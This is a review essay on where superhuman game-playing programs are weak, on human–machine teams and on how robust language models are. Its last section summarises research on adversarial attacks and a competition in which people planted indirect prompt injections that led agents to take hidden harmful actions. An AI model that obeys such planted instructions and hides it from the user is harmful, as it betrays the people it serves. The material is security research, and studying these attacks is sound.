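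Kramnik won the second and third games. In the second, he induced several early mistakes, but Fritz then defended so stubbornly that he almost settled for a draw, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002). ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) describes the third as a five-hour struggle in which he came back from an inferior position.

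Kramnik drew game four to lead 3–1, then lost the next two games. In game five, with 15 minutes left for six moves, he blundered a piece while trying to avoid a long, unpleasant endgame, according to ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002). ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) reports that he had a clear advantage in game six but gave up a piece for an attack that he hoped would produce the most beautiful game of his career. Programs were at their best in this sort of fight, and Fritz found the defence. Later analysis suggests that Kramnik resigned a position he could have drawn. In game seven he got another typical anti-computer position but could not exploit it, and both that game and the last were drawn.

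Fritz did lose to slow play, so a program roughly as strong as the world champion had a real weakness. But Kramnik could not exploit it reliably, even after months of practice. Doing so required hours of accurate play, during which a person gets tired, runs short of time or, as in game six, is tempted by a more attractive move. The cyclic attack on KataGo was far more reliable, even when an amateur used it, although KataGo was much further above human strength than Fritz.

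### How the tactics lost their force

In the second game of his 2003 match against X3D Fritz, Kasparov obtained a blocked position, as ChessBase recorded, but lost after a blunder. In 2006 Kramnik played a newer version of Deep Fritz and again tried the slow approach, which had won him two games in 2002. He steered the first five games into positional contests and drew four, losing the other when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Some commentators think he missed a win in the first game. Needing a win to level the match, he switched to a more aggressive opening in the last game and lost that too.

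Faster hardware is probably not the whole reason. The Chessprogramming wiki gives Deep Fritz's speed in Bahrain as about 3.5 million positions a second, and in 2006 it evaluated about 8 million. By the formula above, the extra speed adds about half a ply if b is 6, and less than one ply even if better pruning has reduced b to 3. The program had also gone from version 7 to version 10 by then, and six games are too few to separate the effects of these changes from luck.

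Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, note that successes with anti-computer tactics became rarer as programs improved, and cite Hikaru Nakamura as an exception. In 2008 he beat Rybka, then the top program, in a blitz game with three minutes per player. He closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka overreached. More recently he used similar tactics to draw with the program Mittens.

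Almost all modern programs, including Stockfish, also use a neural network to evaluate positions, following AlphaZero. A network that has learned from the results of complete games can score a slow advantage even when the search does not reach the moves where that advantage takes effect. The finding that people can beat programs with slow plans therefore does not hold in practice for top programs.

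### Fortresses

A related failure, misjudging fortresses, has lasted longer. A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. The evaluation function counts the extra pieces and shows a large advantage. The search has to go very deep to correct this, because neither side makes progress in any line until the game is drawn by repetition or under the fifty-move rule, which applies after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move.

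In one of the puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues used, which is related to a position by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has three bishops and a knight, and White has only a king and pawns. White's pawns block all of Black's pawns and stand on dark squares, where the bishops can't attack them because all three move on light squares. The other black pieces are trapped behind their own pawns. White draws by moving the king back and forth between two dark squares. A person can see in a minute or so that Black can never break through.

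Penrose proposed his puzzle to learn what is unique about the human brain, but the results don't support so large a conclusion. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, assembled a Penrose set of 53 puzzles of this general kind and a Challenge set of 15 others that trick engines and have solutions several moves long. A version of AlphaZero that had trained for less than a day solved 4 percent of the Penrose set and 12 percent of the Challenge set. After the researchers started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96 percent and 76 percent. With further help in exploring unusual moves, it solved all of the Penrose set and 94 percent of the Challenge set.

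The program had thus mostly lacked familiarity with the right kind of position, but what it learned was narrow. When the researchers trained it on some variations of each Penrose position and tested it on others, it got 88 percent right. When they left out Penrose's original position and all its variations and trained it on the rest of the set, it got only 12 percent of the omitted positions right. Similarly, during its repair, KataGo quickly improved on the loops in its training but failed on loops of a new shape.

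### A team of AlphaZeros

Training a more varied group of players is one of the remedies that researchers have suggested for Go, and Zahavy and colleagues tried a version of it in chess. Their network plays as ten different players, with an extra input that indicates which one. Each player i learns from a reward that combines the result of the game, r_e, with a bonus for playing differently, r_d:

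r = (1 − λᵢ) · r_d + λᵢ · r_e

The bonus rewards a player whose pieces tend to stand in different places from those of its most similar teammate. Once the difference reaches a set amount, the bonus falls to zero, and beyond that it becomes a penalty, which stops the players from becoming different by playing badly. One player has λ set to 1, so it learns only to win. The whole team trained on the same number of games as a single AlphaZero.

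For each puzzle, all ten players search separately, and a rule picks one player's answer based on the players' own estimates. The researchers also counted how often at least one of the ten found the solution. This is the upper limit for any such rule, which has to choose without knowing the solution. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by fully trained players with 100 million simulations per position, and by the 2016 and 2022 versions of Stockfish with 20 minutes per move. Hard Talkchess is a set of 200 positions that enthusiasts collected because engines found them difficult.

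| Puzzle set | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Team, player chosen by rule | Team, any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose (53) | 32 | 57 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Challenge (15) | 47 | 51 | 30 | 42 | 53 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 74 | 88 | 66 | 78 | 84 |

The team did better than a single AlphaZero on all three sets, most clearly on Hard Talkchess, where much of the remaining difficulty was recognising which player was right. On the Penrose set, all ten players together still missed almost half the puzzles, so this kind of diversity did not remove the blind spot. The comparison used only one training run of each system.

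Stockfish improved unevenly between the two versions. Its score rose by 24 points on the Penrose set but by less than one puzzle on the Challenge set. More thinking time also helped. Stockfish 15 solved 42 percent of the Penrose set with 2 minutes per move, and more with 20. Crystal, a program derived from Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, solved 54 percent in 2 minutes and 58 percent in 20. The added code therefore made a large difference at 2 minutes per move but hardly any at 20.

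These results suggest that the weakness shrinks slowly as programs get stronger. Stockfish 15 was far stronger than any human player but still misjudged more than 40 percent of these fortress and Penrose positions after 20 minutes. Newer versions may well do better. The researchers chose the positions because they confuse programs, so the percentages don't measure how often such positions come up in games. The Penrose set also tests whether a program evaluates a position correctly, and a program that misjudges a fortress as winning will usually draw rather than lose. Unlike the loops in Go, these positions give an opponent no obvious way to win game after game.

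### What an extra ply is worth

Another early finding related search depth to playing strength. In 1982 Ken Thompson had his program Belle, then the world computer champion, play matches against copies of itself that searched one ply less. Each additional ply was worth an average of 246 rating points between 3 and 8 plies, and 217 in a second experiment from 4 to 9 plies. Other teams found gains of around 200 points for their own programs, and people began to describe the gain as a nearly constant 200 points a ply.

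Each of Thompson's matches lasted 20 games. If the deeper program scores 75 percent over 20 games, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.097, so the 95 percent interval runs from 56 to 94 percent. That corresponds to a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points. Matches this short could not have shown whether the gain from deeper search was constant or falling.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, tried to settle the question with far more games. He used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, and played between 1,050 and 3,000 games at each step from 5 to 12 plies. He first checked that his opening positions were fair by playing 2,500 games between identical copies of the program, in which White scored 51.4 percent.

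| Depths compared (plies) | Deeper side's wins | Draws | Deeper side's losses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

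The gain per ply falls by about half. Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the deepest steps produced smaller gains than the shallowest, but he could not determine exactly how fast the gain declines. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them better than Heinz had claimed.

The seven steps add up to an 880-point lead for the 12-ply program over the 5-ply one. At Belle's figure of 200 points a ply, the lead would have been 1,400. By the Elo formula, the 5-ply program should score about one point in 160 games if it is 880 points behind, but only one in 3,000 if it is 1,400 behind. Part of the error comes from applying Belle's figure to another program. But extrapolating from Fritz's own first two steps, which average 164 points, would still give 1,148, or 268 too many.

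The decline is harder to interpret. The deeper program's losses stay at around 11 percent throughout, while its wins turn into draws. This would be expected if both sides were making fewer losing mistakes, since well-played chess games often end in draws. It does not necessarily mean that deeper search has stopped finding better moves. Heinz describes experiments with two other programs, Crafty and DarkThought, in which an extra ply still changed the preferred move in about 15 percent of positions at depths up to 14 and 16. A rating gap measures how often one side wins, so it can shrink even when extra depth keeps changing the program's choices at the same rate.

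Junghanns and colleagues had suggested in 1997 that the decline was present all along, but that shallow programs' many errors hid it. Heinz did not think they had proved this. If they were right, weak programs were a poor guide to strong ones here because, after the deeper program made a mistake, the shallower one had many chances to make a bigger one.

The value of a ply also depends on the rest of the program. In 1990 Hitech's developers compared it with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech, perhaps because search can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Each match had only 16 games, so the difference could be chance.

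### Testing a change at two speeds

If the value of search depends on how strong the program already is, the value of any other improvement may too. Stockfish's developers account for this in their testing. They first play the changed program against the current one in very fast games, with about ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move. If the change passes, they repeat the test with about six times as long. Fast games take little computing time, so the developers use them to reject most bad ideas, then use the slower games to check whether the gain remains when the programs search more deeply.

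The developers compare how likely the results are if the change gains a small number of rating points with how likely they are if it gains nothing. With a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, they stop the test once the results are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, accepting the change if the results favour a gain and rejecting it if they favour no gain. Passing the first test shows only that the change helps at that speed.

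The team of AlphaZeros gained less over the best single player when the players were stronger. With the quickly trained network and a million simulations, choosing among the players solved 7.3 percentage points more of a set of 560 Lichess puzzles than the best single player did. With the fully trained network and 100 million simulations, the gain was 1.7 points. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since the stronger single player already solved 96 percent of the puzzles. On Hard Talkchess, where there was more room to improve, the gain fell only from 11.1 to 9.2 points.

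The players' variety also depended on how far they searched. Over 3,233 opening positions, the team proposed an average of 1.26 different moves per position with 1 simulation per move, 2.45 with 400 and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the spinning-top model, in which there are fewer ways to play at high levels than at middling ones. The other is that the team had trained with 400 simulations per move, so its variety was tuned to that setting. If the second is right, it is a reason for caution about experiments at a single strength, because variety would peak at whatever setting the researchers used for training.

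### What changed together

Heinz could attribute his result to depth because he held everything else fixed, but historically, programs improved in several ways at once. In 2009 a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, so better search and evaluation had more than made up for a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in speed. When anti-computer tactics stopped working, programs were searching deeper, skipping more of the lines that didn't matter and judging quiet positions better. The match results don't show which of these improvements removed the weakness, or whether a program that had only become faster would still have it.

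The engines' opponents also changed. The 2006 match was the last major one between a human and an engine on equal terms, and strong players have since used engines mostly for preparation. The lack of human wins after that date is therefore partly due to a lack of games. Engines still play one another constantly, which is a severe test of ordinary strength, but they are designed to play good chess rather than to find a particular engine's weaknesses.

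## Human and machine teams when the machine is an equal and when it is far stronger

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match with a chess engine as his partner. Games like these led to the widely repeated claim that a person and a machine together make better decisions than either alone. Much of the chess evidence comes from years when the best programs were only slightly stronger than the best players, so the claim may not hold for today's engines.

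To test the claim, we have to know what the team is being compared with. Let T, H and M be the average performance of the team, the human alone and the machine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two quantities:

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, M)

A team shows augmentation when it plays better than the person alone, and synergy when it plays better than either member alone. A beginner who copies every move from a strong engine gets enormous augmentation but no synergy. When the machine is far stronger than the person, augmentation is easy to achieve, but synergy requires the person to improve on the machine's play.

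### Advanced and freestyle chess

In June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in a new format Kasparov called "advanced chess". Each player had an hour on the clock and a computer running the program Fritz. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but that the assisted match ended 3–3. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that engines can even out a difference between two people when both have one, but it doesn't show that either team was better than Fritz alone.

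In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and that Hydra, which crushed the grandmaster Michael Adams that same year, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, who used three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said he was sure this holds in all fields where people and machines cooperate.

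That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. Nobody entered the winners' three computers without the winners, so some of their advantage may have come from having extra computing power or from comparing several programs' suggestions. But theirs was not the only such success. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, note that human–machine teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although programs were already superhuman. (The second tournament went to Zorchamp, an entry that ran on Hydra, so Hydra was not always outclassed.)

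"Superhuman" meant a modest lead at the time, only about 120 rating points if judged by Deep Fritz's win over Kramnik in 2006. The amateurs, however, were presumably much weaker than their own engines and still seem to have helped. They had to decide which positions to give more computing time and which program to trust, and a person can be good at this without being able to beat the program.

Later results are less favourable to the teams. In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best human–machine team came third. Kasparov said that year he was still confident that a team with the right operator could beat the top engines.

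### Correspondence chess with modern engines

Correspondence chess is a better place to look for a human contribution, because players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In each of its recent world championship finals, 17 players play one another once, for a total of 136 games. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* give the official results of those two finals. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes his own result and an earlier one in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

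| Final | Years | Champion's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 more wins than losses |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 wins, 10 draws |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 wins, 13 draws |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players shared the title |

One of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. For the next final, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and only ten wins, all of which resulted from the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. If we treat the games as independent, the chance of 126 draws in a row would have been less than 5 percent if the true rate of decisive games were above about 2.4 percent.

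Edwards gives an example of how he used to win. Engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an ending the opponent could hold with a blockade. He had worked out beforehand that a rook move led to a winning ending, too far ahead for the engines to see. Fortresses expose much the same weakness. He thinks neural-network engines have left people little except slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure, and even that may not be enough. He tried it against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final and needed 37 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but not before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw. He switched plans, but the game was still drawn.

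These results show that whatever people now add to an engine rarely wins a game against another person with an engine. People may still contribute something, because draws would also be common if everyone contributed equally, or if the engines made so few losing mistakes that a better human partner had nothing to exploit.

A direct test would pit a person with an engine against an engine alone, but few such results are on record. ICCF's *… but they need to use their own brains!!* mentions that Arno Nickel, a grandmaster playing with computer help, lost overall to six engines in correspondence games. In the forum discussion *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, Kaan describes drawing a test game against an unassisted engine running under strict restrictions. Neither result shows synergy, though one drawn game is weak evidence either way.

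The rest is mostly opinion, much of it from correspondence chess players who want their own contribution to matter. The ICCF article argues that human brains still make a difference. In the same forum discussion, *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, Berger hopes that a champion with an engine would beat an engine alone, since correspondence chess would otherwise be futile. He says that engines still misevaluate some opening lines, but that such cases have become rare and people usually need another engine or high-level analysis to find them. A commenter in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* recommends looking for mistakes in opening books and comparing several engines.

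The most concrete example on the optimistic side, from another forum thread, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, is a correspondence game that the grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran won with moves the engines had not selected. (NNUE is the kind of neural network that Stockfish uses.) People remember the game because he won it, so it doesn't show how often departing from the engine's choice gains nothing or loses. Human help may therefore still matter occasionally, particularly in the opening, but it is too small or too rare to show up in top-level results.

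### How correcting a machine can make it worse

Simple arithmetic shows how the benefit can reverse even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose a machine errs in a fraction e of its decisions. A person checks each decision, corrects a fraction c of the errors, and wrongly overrules a fraction f of the correct choices. The team's error rate is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A person might correct half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrule 10 percent of its correct choices. If the machine errs 20 percent of the time, the person leaves 10 errors in every 100 decisions and adds 8, so the team errs 18 percent of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. If the machine errs only 2 percent of the time, the person leaves 1 error in every 100 decisions and adds an average of 9.8, so the team errs 10.8 percent of the time, more than five times as often as the machine alone.

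The person helps only if

e > f / (c + f)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. If the machine errs only 2 percent of the time, better detection alone would not be enough for the person to improve on it. A person who caught every error but still overruled 10 percent of the correct choices would raise the error rate to 9.8 percent. To help, a person who catches half the errors must wrongly overrule no more than about 1 percent of the correct choices.

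The example assumes that every decision is simply right or wrong, that all errors are equally harmful, and that c and f don't change as the machine improves. Each assumption could be false. A very strong machine's remaining errors may be harder for a person to see, which would lower c, and people may learn to defer to a reliable machine, which would lower f. If f fell to 0.5 percent while c stayed at one half, the team with the 2 percent machine would err about 1.5 percent of the time, less often than the machine alone. And if missing one of the machine's errors did more than 9.8 times as much harm as wrongly overruling it, the person in the original example would be worth keeping despite the team's higher error rate.

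A strong machine might also make errors that a person finds easy to recognise. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack is an extreme case. An amateur who watched for large loops and otherwise let KataGo play could prevent those losses, but would add practically nothing in ordinary games. The arithmetic for a weaker supervisor checking a stronger system therefore needs care, because a single average for c can hide a type of error that the supervisor would catch every time.

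### Experiments outside games

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured in different units, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation.

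On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members (g = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which member was better alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed both members (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54) but still better than the person (g = 0.74).

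One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the person's skill by using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In every 100 bird images, people correctly overruled the AI 17 more times than they wrongly overruled it, but in every 100 reviews, they wrongly overruled it 4 more times than they corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, as in the arithmetic above.

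These findings fit the prediction that synergy turns negative as the machine becomes stronger than the human, but they compare different experiments instead of tracking one task as an AI improves at it. The experiments where the AI was better may differ from the others in many ways. Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was negative when teams chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly positive on average when they created content (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. And an AI with 73 percent accuracy is hardly superhuman, even if it beats people who score 55 percent.

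More recent experiments, with generative AI, show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find new studies and extract their results. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss is larger than the −0.23 found earlier, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it has grown.

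Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91 percent can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Synergy was better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause. The extracted data may also contain mistakes, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a second AI agent to check more.

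### Knowing when the weaker partner is right

Chess allows a more controlled test, because researchers can fix the weaker partner and vary the stronger one. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated teams of Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, and Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Maia played at a rating of about 1900, and neither program searched ahead. The team played any move the two programs agreed on, and a "manager" picked one of their moves when they disagreed. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

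With a Leela network about as strong as Maia, every kind of manager that they designed for the job produced synergy.

| Player or manager | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, searching one ply | 47.8% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result with deeper search | 50.1% |
| Team managed by a network trained for the job | 54.4% |
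| Team managed by an "oracle" | 79.9% |

The trained network saw only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned from game results which partner to trust. It did better than a chess expert. At its deepest setting, the Stockfish manager would have scored 94 percent playing its own moves, but it added little by choosing between the partners. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would. This gives some support to Kasparov's emphasis on process over chess skill.

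They then replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks and strengthened the opponent to match. Both the trained network and Stockfish still produced synergy with the weakest of the three, but neither did with the two stronger ones, because the fixed partner had become too weak for either manager to identify when it was right.

The oracle still produced large gains. It played out both suggested moves against an exact copy of the opponent, then went back and chose the one with the better result. It rarely relied on the weaker partner, which suggests that a few important decisions accounted for most of the benefit. But choosing moves by their results rewards luck as well as good judgement, since one of two equally good moves may happen to win against this particular opponent. The teams contained no real people, and the oracle's score is a generous estimate of what a real person could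 contribute.

### The best partner for a weaker player

People often have to work with a machine rather than correct it, and a large gap in strength then creates a different problem. A strong engine may choose a move that works only if the next few moves are accurate, and a weaker partner who has to play those moves may not find them.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied teams of one strong and one weak player in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using two team versions of chess. In tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team paired the same Maia with Leela.

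The researchers built three alternatives to Leela that take the weak partner into account. One searches ahead using Maia's predictions. Another looks two plies ahead, averaging over who might make each move. The third is Leela with further training in team games. The teams with these programs all beat Leela's team in both versions of the game. The two-ply program did best in tag team, where its team scored 66.5 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 120 rating points. Yet it scored only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess, which makes it about 315 points weaker as a player.

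Hamade and colleagues traced the advantage by measuring how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the two-ply program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points each compared with 1.16. But the program's partner lost only 3.37 points a move, compared with 4.21 for the identical Maia on Leela's team. The partner had easier positions to play, which more than made up for the program's weaker moves. Some of the difference came from the program setting traps for the other team's Maia, which is useful in a contest but doesn't help its own partner.

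A team with a second Maia in the strong partner's role lost to Leela's team, so being weak was not enough to make a good partner. The adjustment also had to suit the partner. With 23 models that each imitated a particular human player, the two-ply program's median score fell to 53.3 percent, and it had a statistically clear lead with 18 of them. Programs designed for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which is about as strong as Maia but makes different kinds of mistakes.

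Hamade and colleagues did not test people, but the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing the same. When he plays the brain with a weaker hand, he often passes over the best move for one that suits his partner. The finding that a stronger engine makes a better teammate fails here because of the gap in skill. If the partner could follow up every move, there would be no reason to choose a worse one.

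### Learning from a stronger machine

A person who can't improve a machine's decisions may still learn from them, provided the machine is stronger in at least some positions. Kasparov saw signs of this in chess, where young players with engines at home no longer needed a professional trainer from an early age. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and younger players had broken it 20 times by 2010.

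Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect in Go. They examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the quality of each move by comparing KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own preferred move. The scores changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available the following year.

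The professionals also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in their data. This point tends to come later as the record of games grows, but after 2016 it shifted earlier. New moves also improved more than familiar ones. Before superhuman programs, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse on the index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only 0.09 points worse.

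Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the professionals' improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because they also improved where memory would be little help. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

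The study compares periods before and after a single event and has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes around 2016 could have contributed. Players who study programs like KataGo may also learn to favor the same moves as KataGo, which would then rate those moves highly even when they are wrong. KataGo's weakness in evaluating large loops is probably not a serious problem in the first 60 moves, but rating the moves with a program that was trained differently would be a useful check.

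## Evidence from general-purpose AI models

Go and chess programs only play games, and many of the strongest learned by self-play. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, start by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train them further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of their answers, and on tasks that a computer can score. Many now also work as agents, which take actions such as running code or using a web browser. If self-play causes KataGo's weakness to loops, language models might not have a similar weakness. But if KataGo has it because training rarely reaches certain situations, language models should have weaknesses of their own, since nobody can train a model on every possible text.

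Language models have no single scale of strength. Researchers use stand-ins, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a combined score on many tests, or an Elo rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It also can't be compared with a world champion, as a game-playing system can, because no person is the best at everything.

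Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo partly because it was superhuman by a large margin, while language models were "still subhuman at many tasks" in 2023. That description quickly became outdated. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But progress is uneven. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, still did not believe that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would enable fully automated AI research. None of the experiments below measured a lead over the best humans comparable to KataGo's. They can show whether failures fade as models improve, but are less informative about what happens far above human strength.

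### Robustness and model size

The closest counterpart to the Go attacks is altering a model's input to make it fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The main attack added ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of the input, using the model's gradients to search for ones likely to cause a mistake. Howe and colleagues counted only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its failures can't simply reflect an inability to do the task.

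Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. Model size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

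This is evidence against size alone making models robust, but it doesn't test the insufficient-capability explanation very well. The smallest Pythia model classified 98 percent of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest classified 99 percent. The largest model therefore had much more capacity but was hardly any better at the task, whereas KataGo's later checkpoints were much better at Go than its earlier ones.

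Howe and colleagues then trained the models on attacked examples, generating new ones against the current model in each round. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computing, because they use more to process each example. They were also more robust when the researchers moved the added text from the end of the input to a point 90 percent of the way through. When the added text came at the beginning, the earlier training didn't reliably protect models of any size. KataGo's defences were similarly unreliable when the loops changed shape.

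To compare attack and defence, let D be the computing spent on this defensive training and A the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales, which means that

A = k · Dˢ

where k and s depend on the size of the model. Doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computing to keep up with a doubled defence. The slope s was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker gains if both sides double their spending. But for larger models the whole line was higher, meaning that the same defensive spending made an attack more expensive. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it. That is the most hopeful result for the insufficient-capability explanation in this work, although it requires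 extrapolating well beyond 12 billion parameters from a spam filter.

Results for ordinary rewording are more favourable, although reliability stopped improving at the largest model size. *FLUKE* (2025) changed the wording of mathematics problems and measured how unreliable this made Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. With spelling changes, unreliability fell from 10 percent at 8 billion parameters to 2 percent at 70 billion, and stayed at 2 percent at 405 billion. With negation, it went from 22 to 17 to 18 percent. A researcher who had tested only the two smaller models might have expected the largest to do much better.

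### Attacks on current agents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent may read, such as emails or web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

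People found successful attacks against every model tested. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the more capable models. Capability and robustness were weakly correlated.

Even a success rate of 0.5 percent may be a concern when an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139 attempts at that rate, and within 8 at a rate of 8.5 percent. The number of successful attacks on each model also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks, though they could reuse an idea in a new scenario or with new wording. But the participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see the conversation so far. Real attackers usually know less, so the rates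 don't indicate how often such attacks succeed in everyday use.

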